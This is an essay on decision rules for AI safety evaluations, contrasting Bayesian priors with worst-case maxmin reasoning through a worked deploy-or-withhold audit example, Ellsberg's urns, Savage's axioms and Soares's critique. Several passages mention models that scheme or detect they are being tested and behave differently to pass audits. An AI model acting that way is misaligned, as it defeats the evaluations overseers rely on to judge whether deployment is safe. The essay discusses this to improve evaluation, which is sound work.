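# Worst-case and Bayesian standards for judging AI safety when the odds of hidden misbehaviour are unknown

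## The evaluator's decision and what it means not to know the odds

An AI safety evaluation is a set of tests that a developer or an outside body runs on an AI model to find out whether releasing it would be dangerous. The results inform a decision, usually whether to deploy the model or withhold it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, treats such testing as an inference from a model's performance on the test to its behaviour under conditions the test left out. The inference is never certain, because a model that behaves well in ten thousand trials may still misbehave in a situation unlike any of them. The evaluator would therefore like to know the probability of hidden misbehaviour, which is often unknown.

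Under a Bayesian standard, the evaluator assigns the danger a probability anyway, updates it on the test result and takes the action with the higher expected value. Under a worst-case standard, the evaluator picks the action that would do best if the danger were as probable as present knowledge allows. Under other rules, the evaluator considers a range of probabilities, or limits how far the decision could fall short of the best one in hindsight.

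All of these rules concern a model's *disposition*, which is how it would behave in every situation, including those no test covers. The evaluator's *threat model* is a list of the dangerous dispositions and misuses that the evaluation should rule out.

Companies already tie releases to assessments of this kind. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, allows external deployment only after an acceptable assessment of the model against capability thresholds. Outsiders can find it hard to tell how a piece of evidence affected the decision. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) concerns the company's argument that its models lacked the ability to scheme, meaning to covertly pursue their own aims. The reviewers could not tell whether that argument had influenced the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 or was only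 research.

### A decision with numbers

Real evaluations involve many dispositions and many possible results, but an invented case with two of each keeps the arithmetic simple. The model is either sound or unsafe in the way the threat model describes. Deploying a sound model is worth +1, in whatever unit the evaluator uses for benefit. Deploying an unsafe one is worth −20, and withholding the model is worth 0 in either case.

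| | Model is sound | Model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | +1 | −20 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 |

The evaluator can audit the model first. The audit exposes an unsafe model 80% of the time (its *detection rate*) and never flags a safe one, so any model it exposes is unsafe. A *clean result*, meaning an audit that finds no misbehaviour, is inconclusive because every safe model produces one and so does one in five unsafe models.

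The evaluator knows only that the model has between a 1% and a 30% chance of being unsafe. Experience with comparable models rules out anything lower or higher but gives no reason to favour one figure in the range over another.

Write p for the probability that the model is unsafe, as the evaluator sees it at the moment of deciding. Deploying brings +1 with probability 1 − p and −20 with probability p, so its expected value is

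(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−20) = 1 − 21p.

Withholding has a payoff of 0, so deploying is better only if 1 − 21p is above zero. This puts the break-even point at p = 1/21, or about 4.8%, and p must be below it. If the evaluator decides without an audit, p is the *prior*, the probability before any test result. After an audit, p is the *posterior*, the probability updated on the result.

Kaur derives the same threshold from odds. Let L be the loss from deploying an unsafe model divided by the loss from delaying a sound one. An evaluator with a definite probability does best to deploy when the odds of "unsafe" against "sound" are at most 1/L. With L = 20, the threshold is odds of 1 to 20, or a probability of 1/21. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies a lower-stakes case, in which a medical decision-maker takes advice from an AI that may be aligned or misaligned. Treating a patient who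 needs it is worth 1, treating one who does not is worth −1, and leaving a patient alone is worth 0. Because the gain and loss are equal, treatment makes sense whenever the probability that the patient does not need it is at most one half. The threshold falls from one half to under 5% purely because the loss grows from 1 to 20. It depends on the stakes, and a better or worse audit would not change it.

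### Known odds and unknown odds

If the evaluator knew that 3% of such models were unsafe, the decision would still be a gamble, but at known odds. Economists call this *risk*. The range from 1% to 30% is a case of *ambiguity*, or Knightian uncertainty, because the evaluator cannot justify a single probability for each possibility. The second name comes from the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished measurable from unmeasurable uncertainty in 1921.

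For some decades the distinction between risk and uncertainty seemed unnecessary. Frank Ramsey, and later the statistician Leonard Savage, argued that a person's bets reveal their probabilities. Someone who would rather stake a prize on rain than on sunshine thinks rain more likely, even if they say they don't know the odds. Savage showed that anyone whose choices obey a short list of axioms behaves as if they had assigned probabilities to everything, and so treats all uncertainty as risk.

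Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), replied with choices that no assignment of probabilities can explain. His first example has two urns of 100 balls each. One contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other contains red and black balls in an undisclosed proportion. A player names a colour and wins $100 if a ball of that colour is drawn. Most people Ellsberg asked had no preference between red and black within either urn, yet they preferred the 50–50 urn whether they were betting on red or on black. Let q be the player's probability of drawing red from the undisclosed urn. Preferring the 50–50 urn for red requires q to be less than one half, while preferring it for black requires 1 − q to be less than one half, so no value of q is consistent with both preferences.

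His second example needs only one urn. It holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportion.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People very commonly prefer I to II and IV to III. If the three colours have probabilities r, b and y, preferring I to II means r > b, and preferring IV to III means b + y > r + y. Subtracting y from both sides of the second inequality gives b > r, which contradicts the first. These preferences also violate Savage's sure-thing principle, an axiom under which a choice between two bets must not depend on any outcome where both pay the same. Bets I and II both pay $0 on yellow, and III and IV both pay $100, so changing that shared payment should not change the preference.

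Fear of a bad prize cannot account for this, because the worst prize is $0 in every bet. The player knows the odds of winning bets I and IV, which are one third and two thirds, but the chance of winning bet II could be anything from zero to two thirds. Ellsberg attributed the difference to the quality of the information, meaning its amount, its reliability and how far its sources agree. He called this quality ambiguity and expected it to be high for the results of research and development and for the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent. When he supposed that the player had already drawn one red and one black ball from the urn with undisclosed proportions, people grew somewhat less reluctant to bet on it but kept the same preferences.

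Ellsberg admitted that his evidence was informal. He asked people what they would do and gave them time to reconsider. Some, including the economists Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson, kept to the axioms. Many others broke them and wanted to keep doing so after the conflict was pointed out. Savage was one of them when Ellsberg last tested him. *Ellsberg 1961* (Moscati, 2024) surveys the large experimental and theoretical literature that the article started. In *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) conclude that the phenomenon conflicts with the hypothesis that subjective probabilities can represent people's uncertain beliefs.

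According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), however, some experiments find the pattern rarer than its reputation suggests, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain it by people's suspicion that whoever offers a bet at undisclosed odds may have rigged them. On that account, an ordinary probability model that allows for cheating can reproduce Ellsberg's choices. The urn experiments show how people choose, but they do not settle whether people ought to choose that way, which is what an evaluator needs to know.

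A single probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a coin that has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses with a coin that nobody has ever tossed. A Bayesian may well give heads a probability of one half in both cases, though only the first figure is based on evidence. Similarly, an evaluator who writes down 15% because 15 of the last 100 comparable models turned out unsafe has more evidence for that figure than one who writes it down because it is near the middle of a range.

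### Priors and evidence are separate layers

The evaluator's problem contains two collections of probabilities that are easy to confuse. The first, the *set of priors*, is about the model's disposition. It contains every prior that the evaluator's knowledge does not rule out, which in the example means every probability of "unsafe" from 1% to 30%. The set is like a committee in which each member has a definite opinion, and the evaluator's state of belief is the whole committee. Fudenberg and Liang build the same kind of set for their medical decision-maker, who considers every distribution that agrees with the historical data.

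The other collection contains an *evidence distribution* for each disposition, which gives the probability of each possible test result for a model with that disposition. The sound model has a 0% chance of exposure and a 100% chance of a clean result, while the unsafe model has an 80% chance of exposure and a 20% chance of a clean result. Statisticians call these probabilities likelihoods. In *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* (2023), Hansen and Sargent insist on separating doubts about likelihoods from doubts about priors. They contrast a decision-maker who trusts the statistical models but not the weights on them with one who accepts the weights but distrusts the models.

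More data affects the two doubts differently. Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, illustrate this with an urn of five balls, each black or white. A coin toss decides the colour of one ball. The player knows nothing about the other four except that they include at least one of each colour. If every draw comes from the same urn and the ball is put back each time, the draws eventually reveal the proportions and the ambiguity disappears. But suppose a new administrator, who knows nothing about what happened before, replaces the four balls before each draw. The player can still hope to learn the colour of the coin-toss ball, but the contents of the next urn remain ambiguous even after a very long series of draws.

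An evaluator who is unsure only about where the odds of hidden misbehaviour fall between 1% and 30% is like the player with the fixed urn. With enough independent audits, each exposing an unsafe model 80% of the time, the evaluator would learn the model's disposition. An evaluator whose audits work better on some models than on others, for reasons nobody understands, is closer to the player with the changing urn.

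The example assumes a detection rate of exactly 80%, but in practice an evaluator would need evidence for that figure. Kaur argues that testers should measure the rate on a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous capability, and observes that laboratories almost never report it. If the model under test infers that it is being evaluated and behaves differently as a result, the rate measured on the reference model will be too high.

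Other writers divide uncertainty in similar ways. *Model Uncertainty* (Marinacci, 2015) separates uncertainty within a model from uncertainty across models. *Three Layers of Uncertainty* (Aydogan, Berger and colleagues, 2022) adds a third layer, the possibility that the correct model is not among the models being considered, and reports experiments on three groups of subjects in which people responded differently to each layer. For a safety evaluator, the missing model would be a dangerous disposition that nobody had included in the threat model.

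### Mixtures and convex sets

When an audit has only two possible results, the chance of exposure fully describes a model's evidence distribution, so each model can be marked as a point on a line from 0 to 1. The sound model is at 0 and the unsafe model is at 0.8. If we pick a model at random from a pool that is 70% sound and 30% unsafe, the chance that the audit exposes it is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. This distribution is a *mixture*, meaning that it is made by choosing at random among other distributions with fixed weights. Changing the weights moves the point along the line between 0 and 0.8.

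A set is *convex* if it contains every mixture of its members. In a drawing, the straight line between any two points of the set stays inside it, as it does for a disc but not for a horseshoe. The *convex hull* of a set is the set with all the missing mixtures added, which is the region a rubber band stretched around it would enclose. The two marks at 0 and 0.8 are not a convex set, since nothing lies between them; their hull is the whole segment from 0 to 0.8. With three possible results, the line becomes a triangle with one corner for each result, and the same definitions apply.

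A *credal set* is a closed, convex set of probability distributions, where "closed" means that it includes its boundary. The range from 1% to 30%, end points included, is a credal set over the two dispositions. If the evaluator had instead heard from two experts, one certain the figure was 1% and the other certain it was 30%, the set would contain only those two values and would not be convex. Its convex hull would again be the full range.

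A prior connects the two layers by supplying the weights for mixing the evidence distributions. At a prior of 1%, the evaluator should expect an exposure with probability 0.8%, and at a prior of 30%, with probability 24%. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), a paper on learning systems that work with sets of models, distinguishes uncertainty that comes with weights, which averages out into a mixture, from Knightian uncertainty, which has no weights and does not average out. Under Knightian uncertainty, those systems value a course of action by the least favourable model in the set.

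A developer can also mix models on purpose. Suppose a regulator forbids lending models that approve fewer than 20% or more than 80% of a standard batch of applications. A company has two models that break the rule, one approving 10% and the other 90%. If it assigns each application to one of them by coin toss, the service as a whole approves 50% and complies, although neither model has improved. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) analyses this manoeuvre, which works because the forbidden region has a gap in the middle and so is not convex.

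### Where the break-even point falls

In the example, where an unsafe deployment means a loss of 20, deploying the model without an audit has an expected value of +0.79 if the probability of "unsafe" is 1%, and of −5.3 if it is 30%. The break-even probability is 4.8%, so the decision depends on which figure in that range the evaluator uses. If the loss were only 2, the break-even point would be one third, above the entire range, and the evaluator could deploy without settling on a figure. If it were 100, a ratio that Kaur uses for a cautious regulator, the break-even point would be 1/101, just below the range, and the evaluator could likewise withhold an untested model. An audit does not remove the difficulty, because the probability of "unsafe" after a clean result depends on the probability before it.

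If the evaluator tries to be neutral by spreading belief evenly over the range, the answer depends on how the question is worded. An even spread over percentages from 1 to 30 averages 15.5%, far above the break-even point. The evaluator could equally describe the range as "one model in N", with N anywhere from 3⅓ to 100. An even spread over N gives an average probability of ln 30 ÷ 96.7, or about 3.5%, which is below break-even. Chandler, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that a distribution that is even over a quantity is uneven over its reciprocal, although the two describe essentially the same thing. Before any audit, the first wording therefore favours withholding the model and the second favours deploying it, though the evaluator knows the same thing in both cases. This leaves open which number between 1% and 30%, if any, the evaluator should use.

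## The case for a single prior

A Bayesian would answer that the evaluator will use some probability anyway. Deploying the system and withholding it are both choices, and anyone who chooses consistently is acting on some probability that the system is unsafe, whether or not they have written it down. Savage gave this argument its standard form in 1954. *Savage for dummies and experts* (Abdellaoui and Wakker, 2020) describes his theorem as the justification of Bayesian expected utility that people find most convincing.

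### Savage's axioms

Savage treated a decision as a choice among *acts*. An act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. Deploying the model, for instance, yields +1 if it is sound and −20 if it is unsafe. His axioms limit how a person may rank acts. In plain words:

1. The person can compare any two acts, and the ranking never runs in a circle.
2. If two acts have the same outcome in some states, those states play no part in the choice between them.
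3. A better outcome stays better whichever state it comes in.
4. Which of two events a person would rather bet on does not depend on the size of the prize.
5. The person prefers at least one outcome to another.
6. The person can divide the possible states so finely that changing an act's outcome in any one piece never overturns a strict preference.

A seventh axiom matters only for acts with infinitely many possible outcomes. Obeying the axioms commits a person to probabilities, to a *utility* for every outcome (a number for how much they value it), and to choosing the act with the highest expected utility. Only one set of probabilities fits a given person's rankings.

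Evaluators can find their own prior by choosing between two bets for the same prize. They win the first if the model is unsafe and the second if they draw a red ball from an urn of 100. An evaluator who prefers the bet on the model when 5 balls are red, prefers the urn when 15 are, and is indifferent at 10 has a prior of 10%. Someone who says that no number of red balls makes the two bets equal is rejecting the first axiom. Savage considered allowing acts that a person cannot compare, since people do feel undecided, but he guessed that this would be unproductive.

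The second axiom expresses the sure-thing principle, which Savage introduced with a story about a businessman who is thinking of buying a property and wonders whether the next election matters. He would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would, so he should buy without waiting to find out. *The Sure-Thing Principle*, a later analysis, points out that Savage used the principle only informally, to motivate both his second and third axioms.

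Bayesians defend the second axiom by noting that only one state will turn out to be real. If the two acts give the same outcome in that state, the choice between them makes no difference. If they don't, the outcome they share in other states never happens. Ellsberg's subjects broke the axiom because they cared how well they knew the odds. Bayesians and their critics disagree mainly about whether that is reasonable.

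Savage offered the axioms as a check on consistency, much like logic. They do not determine which probability is correct, so an evaluator with a prior of 3% and another with a prior of 25% can both obey all of them.

### The example with a 10% prior

Suppose the evaluator settles on a prior of 10%. Deploying without an audit has an expected value of 1 − 21 × 0.1 = −1.1, so the evaluator withholds the model and gets 0.

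If the evaluator audits 1,000 models like this one, about 900 are sound and all of them pass. Of the 100 unsafe models, the audit exposes 80 and misses 20. That leaves 920 clean results, 20 of them from unsafe models, so a clean result lowers the probability that a model is unsafe from 10% to 20/920, or about 2.2%. This is below the break-even point of 4.8%, so the evaluator deploys. Over the 1,000 models, deploying after every clean result gains 900 and loses 20 × 20 = 400, for a net gain of 500. The audit therefore raises the expected value from 0 to 0.5 per model, which makes it worth up to 0.5 per model to the evaluator.

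For any prior p, deploying only after a clean result has an expected value of (1 − p) − 20 × 0.2p = 1 − 5p. This is positive when p is below 20%.

| Prior | Probability of "unsafe" after a clean result | Choice after a clean result | Expected value without audit | Expected value with audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | Deploy | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| 3% | 0.6% | Deploy | 0.37 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 2.2% | Deploy | 0 | 0.50 |
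| 15% | 3.4% | Deploy | 0 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 7.9% | Withhold | 0 | 0 |

The two "neutral" ways of spreading belief over the range gave priors of 15.5% and 3.5%, which led to opposite decisions before the audit. After a clean result they lead to the same decision, because both priors are under 20%.

A Bayesian who fears disaster more than this assigns it a larger loss in the payoffs. If the loss from an unsafe deployment were 100 instead of 20, deploying after clean results would gain 900 and lose 2,000 over the same 1,000 models, so the evaluator would withhold a model even after it passed.

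### Why free information never has negative value

The audit doesn't lower the expected value in any row of the table, and for a Bayesian it never could. The evaluator is always free to ignore the result, so the audit changes the decision only when another action now looks better. Ramsey (1990) proved this in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note he never published himself. Pettigrew (2024) reports in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* that Janina Hosiasson published a proof in 1931, although philosophers of science usually credit I. J. Good's 1967 paper.

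Pettigrew derives the result from the sure-thing principle. At a prior of 10%, an evaluator without an audit withholds the model. If an audit exposes the model, the evaluator still withholds it and is no worse off. If the audit is clean, the evaluator deploys the model and expects about 0.54 instead of 0. Auditing is at least as good as not auditing in either case, so it is at least as good before the evaluator knows the outcome.

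The theorem concerns expected value, so true evidence can still lead to a worse outcome. In Pettigrew's example, you think sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8, while going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, an average of 7, so you stay in. Then you learn, correctly, that it is not raining. Going out now averages 10, so you go, but it turns out to be windy and you get 6 instead of 8. The audit likewise leads to a worse outcome for the 20 unsafe models in 1,000 that pass, because the evaluator would have withheld them without it. The gain from releasing 900 sound models outweighs that loss.

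The theorem requires that the evidence be true and that the possible pieces of evidence not overlap. Pettigrew illustrates what can go wrong otherwise with an example of four equally likely worlds arranged in a ring, where you learn only that you are in your actual world or one of its two neighbours. In world 1 you learn "4, 1 or 2". Two of those are even, so you accept a bet on "even" that pays 4 if you win and costs 6 if you lose. You lose, and in every other world you also accept a losing bet, whereas without the evidence you would have declined to bet. An audit that ends in either exposure or a clean result avoids this problem.

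The theorem also assumes that the observation is free and doesn't change the facts, so it doesn't cover an audit that teaches a model what to hide. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem fails for people with imprecise probabilities under plausible decision rules, and some cautious evaluators find an audit worthless.

### Soares's argument against the worst-case rule

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Knightian uncertainty* that people should reject *maxmin expected utility* ("the worst-case rule"). A person following this rule has a set of priors, evaluates each action by its expected value under the prior least favourable to it, and takes the action that scores highest.

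His opponent is a friend he calls Sir Percy, who knows only that a coin has between a 40% and a 60% chance of having landed heads. Percy can pay 50 cents for a ticket that returns $1.10 on heads, or the same for tails. At the least favourable odds each ticket loses 6 cents on average, so he refuses to buy either one alone. But he buys the pair, which earns 10 cents however the coin landed. No single probability of heads explains why he refuses each ticket alone, because at every value at least one of them makes money on average.

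Soares replies that two Bayesians with odd views would act just like Percy. Paranoid Perry believes that nature always sets the coin's bias against Perry after Perry has chosen a bet. Cautious Caul believes that every possible bias is real in some part of the world, with a sliver of Caul in each part, and cares only about the sliver with the worst odds. Soares finds Perry's belief and Caul's preference unreasonable, and rejects the worst-case rule for the same reasons.

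He first objects that the rule does not lead to cautious choices. In his Game of Drawers, a player must open drawer A or drawer B of a box without knowing which of two boxes it is.

| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99%: lose $1,000; 1%: gain $99,300 (average +$3) | Gain $2 |
| Box 2 | 99%: lose $1,000; 1%: gain $99,500 (average +$5) | Gain $10 |

In the least favourable box, drawer A pays $3 on average and drawer B pays $2. Perry therefore opens A and loses $1,000 ninety-nine times in a hundred. The example shows that the rule protects against unfavourable odds but not against bad luck. It is weaker as a comparison with Bayesians, since a Bayesian who gave Box 1 a probability above five sixths would also open A.

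Soares's remedy is to measure outcomes in utility instead of dollars. He would take a sure $100 over a gamble that pays $101 on 999 faces of a thousand-sided die and costs him $898 on the remaining face, although the gamble pays a tenth of a cent more on average. If the same figures were utilities, he would take the gamble, because they would already account for his dread of the loss. But a follower of the worst-case rule can also convert dollars to utilities, and would then leave drawer A shut as well.

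The complaint against Perry is that Perry treats nature as hostile however favourable the outcomes. Soares would play defensively against a real adversary, which would include a model that schemes to pass its audit, but he would assign a probability to facing one and update it on the evidence. This is a fair objection to anyone who adopts the rule because they think the world is against them. But it goes too far in suggesting that evidence cannot affect such a person, because evidence can remove priors from the set, as repeated draws from an unchanging urn do.

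Soares also denies that the rule helps people be humble about their own judgement. Suppose a tennis match is over and you know that your probability for one player's victory should be 0 or 1, but not which. Under the rule you would refuse a bet at a billion to one on a player of your choice, because under the least favourable prior you have picked the loser. This bad result depends on letting the set of priors include both extremes and on forbidding you to choose the player at random. If you choose by tossing a fair coin, you have a 50% chance of winning whoever won the match, and the rule approves the bet.

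These examples rest on the claim that Knightian uncertainty is a person's ignorance mistaken for a feature of the world. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* defends the opposite view, that such uncertainty is real and may affect the regulation of AI. But it defines the uncertainty as people's inability to assign probabilities to outcomes they can imagine, which is a fact about the people. An evaluator can therefore use the worst-case rule without sharing Perry's belief or Caul's preference, for example because the decision has to be acceptable to people whose priors range from 1% to 30%.

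Finally, Soares asks followers of the worst-case rule, "Why ain't you rich?" Bayesians make money on bets that these followers refuse. In the audit example, this holds if the prior is about right. Where 10% of models are unsafe, the evaluator who deploys after clean results earns 0.5 per model. Where 30% are unsafe, the same policy loses 0.5 per model, and the cautious evaluator who withheld every model ends up richer. Soares gives good reasons to doubt the worst-case rule as a general theory of rational choice, but he gives the evaluator no reason to believe that 10% of models are unsafe. He also allows that the rule may still serve overconfident humans as a rule of thumb.

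### Where a prior might come from

The most obvious source for the prior is the record of similar models. If similar audits have exposed 8% of comparable models as unsafe, and they catch 80% of unsafe ones, then about 8% ÷ 0.8 = 10% were unsafe. Counting only the exposed models would make the prior too low, as would overestimating the detection rate.

An evaluator can then adjust this figure using the model's training history. Suppose a training method is twice as common among unsafe models as among sound ones. Learning that the developer used it raises the odds that the model is unsafe from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of 18%. If the method were three times as common among unsafe models, the prior would be 25%, and a clean result would no longer justify deployment.

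A prior can also come from people's judgement. Long (2025), in *Embracing Ambiguity*, asks each stakeholder for an expected rate of harm and a range likely to contain it, then fits a Beta distribution, a standard family of curves for an unknown rate. Its two parameters, a and b, behave like counts of harmful and harmless cases already seen. The average is a/(a + b), and the larger a + b is, the less new evidence changes that average. Beta(1, 9) and Beta(10, 90) both average 10%, but 20 harmless trials lower the first to 3.3% and the second only to 8.3%. Stating a prior's strength this way partly answers the complaint that a single probability hides how much evidence is behind it.

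### Bayesian evaluation of language models

Long's larger aim is to replace a single toxicity score with a distribution of harm across prompts and *decoding settings*, the controls that govern how randomly a model picks its words. The method has four stages:

1. Spread test points evenly over the possible settings, then use a neural network that estimates its own uncertainty to choose further points where harm is uncertain or close to the acceptable limit.
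2. Record each stakeholder's priors, along with the prompts and settings they are likely to use.
3. Score the outputs with an automatic judge, corrected against a smaller set of better labels.
4. Fit a mixture model in which outputs fall into several clusters of harm, whose shares vary with the prompt, the settings and the stakeholder.

Long first tried this on artificial data with three kinds of harm. The mixture model recovered the true region of acceptable settings, while a smoother statistical model failed to distinguish the three kinds and often underestimated the most serious harm. Choosing test points adaptively took 40% fewer evaluations than spreading them evenly. The comparison favoured the mixture model because Long had generated the data from a mixture.

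A second study used an open model such as Llama-2, with two public sets of prompts, ten outputs per prompt and three simulated groups of stakeholders. Average toxicity was low across many settings, but in some of them the average over the worst outputs and the gap between demographic groups both rose sharply. Adaptive testing used 30% fewer model calls. Long gives every unknown a probability distribution, so despite the paper's title, the method does not deal with ambiguity in Ellsberg's sense.

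In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) give each prompt its own unknown pass rate with a Beta prior, then run the prompt repeatedly and update. On GAIA, a test of web research, a single run suggested that the model could answer 17 of 27 questions, but the most probable number of questions with a pass rate above 90% was 6. On 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, they found a 90% probability that the model refused at least one of the requests less than 2% of the time. An average refusal rate would not reveal that an attacker could repeat such a request and succeed on almost every try.

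The method also runs each new trial on the prompt where it should reduce uncertainty most. This saved 43–44% of the trials on the two agent benchmarks. It saved almost none on JailbreakBench at a 95% refusal threshold, because the model treated nearly all the prompts alike.

Both methods measure behaviour on the kinds of prompt that evaluators supply. Kher and colleagues leave generalising to other prompts for future work. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) comes closer to a prior over dispositions. It infers a distribution over the objectives that could explain a model's behaviour, narrows it with successive updates and flags regions where the inference is unreliable. Its main test separated toxic from non-toxic behaviour, which is much easier than identifying an objective the model is trying to conceal.

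### When the tests find no failures

The most serious objection to a single prior is that it determines the verdict when the evaluator most needs the evidence to do so. A clean audit result cuts every evaluator's odds of "unsafe" to a fifth. But an evaluator who began at 15% deploys while one who began at 25% withholds, and they can't use the audit to settle who is right.

Longer testing does not always make the choice of prior matter less. Two common "uninformative" priors for a failure rate, Beta(1, 1) and Beta(½, ½), give average rates of about 0.1% and 0.05% after 1,000 trials without a failure. After 10,000 clean trials, both rates are about ten times smaller, but one is still twice the other. If the first 1,000 trials had contained 50 failures, both priors would have given a rate of about 5%. Kher and colleagues found that small test budgets did not make their estimates more sensitive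 to the prior, but failures were common on several of their benchmarks, whereas evaluators looking for rare, catastrophic behaviour usually observe no failures.

Bayesians reply that the evaluator should report how the verdict depends on the prior. In the example, the evaluator would recommend deploying the model after a clean result if the prior is below 20%, and withholding it otherwise. People who cannot agree on an exact figure may well agree on whether it is below 20%. If they can't, a second audit may settle the matter. If its misses are independent of the first audit's, two clean results would bring even a prior of 30% down to 1.7%. However, a misbehaving model that passed one audit might pass the other for the same reason, and the second result would then add little.

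The evaluator can also improve the prior, or keep only the parts of it they can defend, as in conservative Bayesian inference. Kher and colleagues cite work by Hsu and Shekhar that uses the results of earlier models to evaluate a new one. A *hierarchical model* extends this by treating each model family's failure rate as a draw from a wider population, so that the estimate for a family with little data also uses data from the others. Long uses this structure for raters within demographic groups, and Kher and colleagues, who gave every prompt a separate prior, suggest it as an extension of their own method. Using other families' data works only if the families are alike in relevant ways, which is doubtful when a developer has changed how it trains its models. The population also needs a prior, and the verdict depends on that prior if no one has yet noticed a failure in any family.

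## The case for guarding against the worst case

An evaluator who can't say which prior is right might stop trying to pick one. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, start from Ellsberg's urn with undisclosed proportions and suggest that the player has too little information to form a prior. They propose that such a player follows the worst-case rule, which gives an action a the value

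V(a) = min over P in C of E_P[u(a)],

where C is the set of priors, u(a) is the utility of the action's outcome and E_P is the expected value calculated with prior P. The player takes the action with the highest V.

### Applying the rule to the audit

In the running example C is the range from 1% to 30%, and the evaluator chooses a plan before seeing the audit result.

| Plan | Value if 1% are unsafe | Value if 30% are unsafe | Worst case |
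|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deploy without an audit | 0.79 | −5.3 | −5.3 |
| Deploy if clean, 80% detection rate | 0.95 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Deploy if clean, 90% detection rate | 0.97 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With the 80% audit, the evaluator withholds the model whatever the result. A clean result lowers the worst-case probability of misbehaviour from 30% to only 7.9%, which is still above the break-even point of 4.8%. A clean result from an audit with a 90% detection rate would lower it to 4.1%. The plan "deploy if clean" would then be worth 1 − 3p, where p is the prior probability of misbehaviour, or 0.1 in the worst case, and the evaluator would adopt it.

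A worst-case evaluator would deploy after a clean result only if the audit catches more than about 88% of unsafe models, whereas a Bayesian with a prior of 10% would deploy if it catches more than 55%. The two therefore disagree only about audits with detection rates between those thresholds, and a developer can satisfy both by improving the audit.

### The axioms behind the rule

Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule from axioms about preferences, as Savage did for expected utility. The prizes in their bets are lottery tickets with known odds, as though a horse race decided which roulette wheel to spin. Like Savage, they require a complete ranking of bets. They also require that small changes in the odds don't cause jumps in preference, and that a bet at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall. They depart from the standard theory in how they treat mixtures of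 bets.

Suppose an urn contains red and black balls, the player knows only that between 30% and 70% are red, and winning is worth 1. A bet on red is worth 0.3 in the worst case, and so is a bet on black. If the player flips a fair coin to choose the colour, the chance of winning is one half whatever the urn contains. The axiom of *uncertainty aversion* requires that someone who is indifferent between two bets like a random mixture of them at least as much as either one. A Bayesian could object that after the flip the player simply holds one of two bets they valued at 0.3. Gilboa and Schmeidler answer that the mixture is a hedge, since each bet does well exactly when the other does badly.

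The standard independence axiom rules out valuing a bet as a hedge. It requires that a person's preference between two bets stay the same when both are mixed with the same third bet. The player who is indifferent between red and black violates the axiom when each bet is mixed half and half with black. The red bet becomes the coin toss, worth 0.5, while the black bet is still a bet on black, worth 0.3. The player now prefers the first mixture because adding a bet on black hedges only the bet on red.

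Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore keep independence only when the third bet pays the same in every state, a condition they call *certainty-independence*. Such a bet cannot hedge against anything, so mixing it in gives the player no reason to change their preference. A player who prefers the red bet (worth 0.3) to a known 25% chance of winning must still prefer it when a coin toss decides whether to replace either option with a known 80% chance. The two options are then worth 0.55 and 0.525.

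By their theorem, a person's preferences obey these axioms exactly when the person ranks bets by V for some utility function and some closed, convex set of priors C. Only one such set fits unless the person is indifferent between everything, so we could infer an evaluator's set from the prices they would pay for bets. Suppose an evaluator values small sums in proportion to the amount and puts the probability that the model is unsafe between 1% and 30%. They would pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if the model is sound, and up to 1 cent for one that returns $1 if it is unsafe. These prices add up to 71 cents, whereas a Bayesian's would add up to $1. The 29-cent difference corresponds to the range's width of 29 percentage points.

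The set C can be interpreted in two ways. It may summarise a person's choices, in which case it reflects temperament as well as information, and someone who knows only that the probability is between 1% and 30% might behave as if the range stopped at 15%. Or C may contain the distributions that could be true in a statistical problem. Gilboa and Schmeidler observe that, on this interpretation, their axioms lead to the minimax criterion of the statistician Abraham Wald, who thought it generally reasonable when a prior does not exist or the experimenter does not know it. A safety evaluator needs the second interpretation, because other people have to be able to check where the 30% came from.

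Another derivation of the worst-case rule starts from comparisons that come out the same under every prior. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* defines a choice as objectively rational if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every prior in the set, and subjectively rational if its minimum expected utility across those priors is at least as high. With the 90% audit, "deploy if clean" beats withholding under every prior from 1% to 30%, so anyone who accepts that range should accept the plan. With the 80% audit, the better option depends on the prior, and the worst-case rule selects withholding, which has the same payoff in every case.

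### Why only the extreme priors matter

The convexity of C may look like an extra assumption. If one expert says 1% and another says 30%, why should the evaluator also consider 12%? Under the worst-case rule it makes no difference whether they do. The expected value of a fixed plan is linear in the prior, which Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, prove in general form. If P is a mixture with weight 1 − λ on P₀ and λ on P₁, then

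E_P[u(a)] = (1 − λ) E_P₀[u(a)] + λ E_P₁[u(a)].

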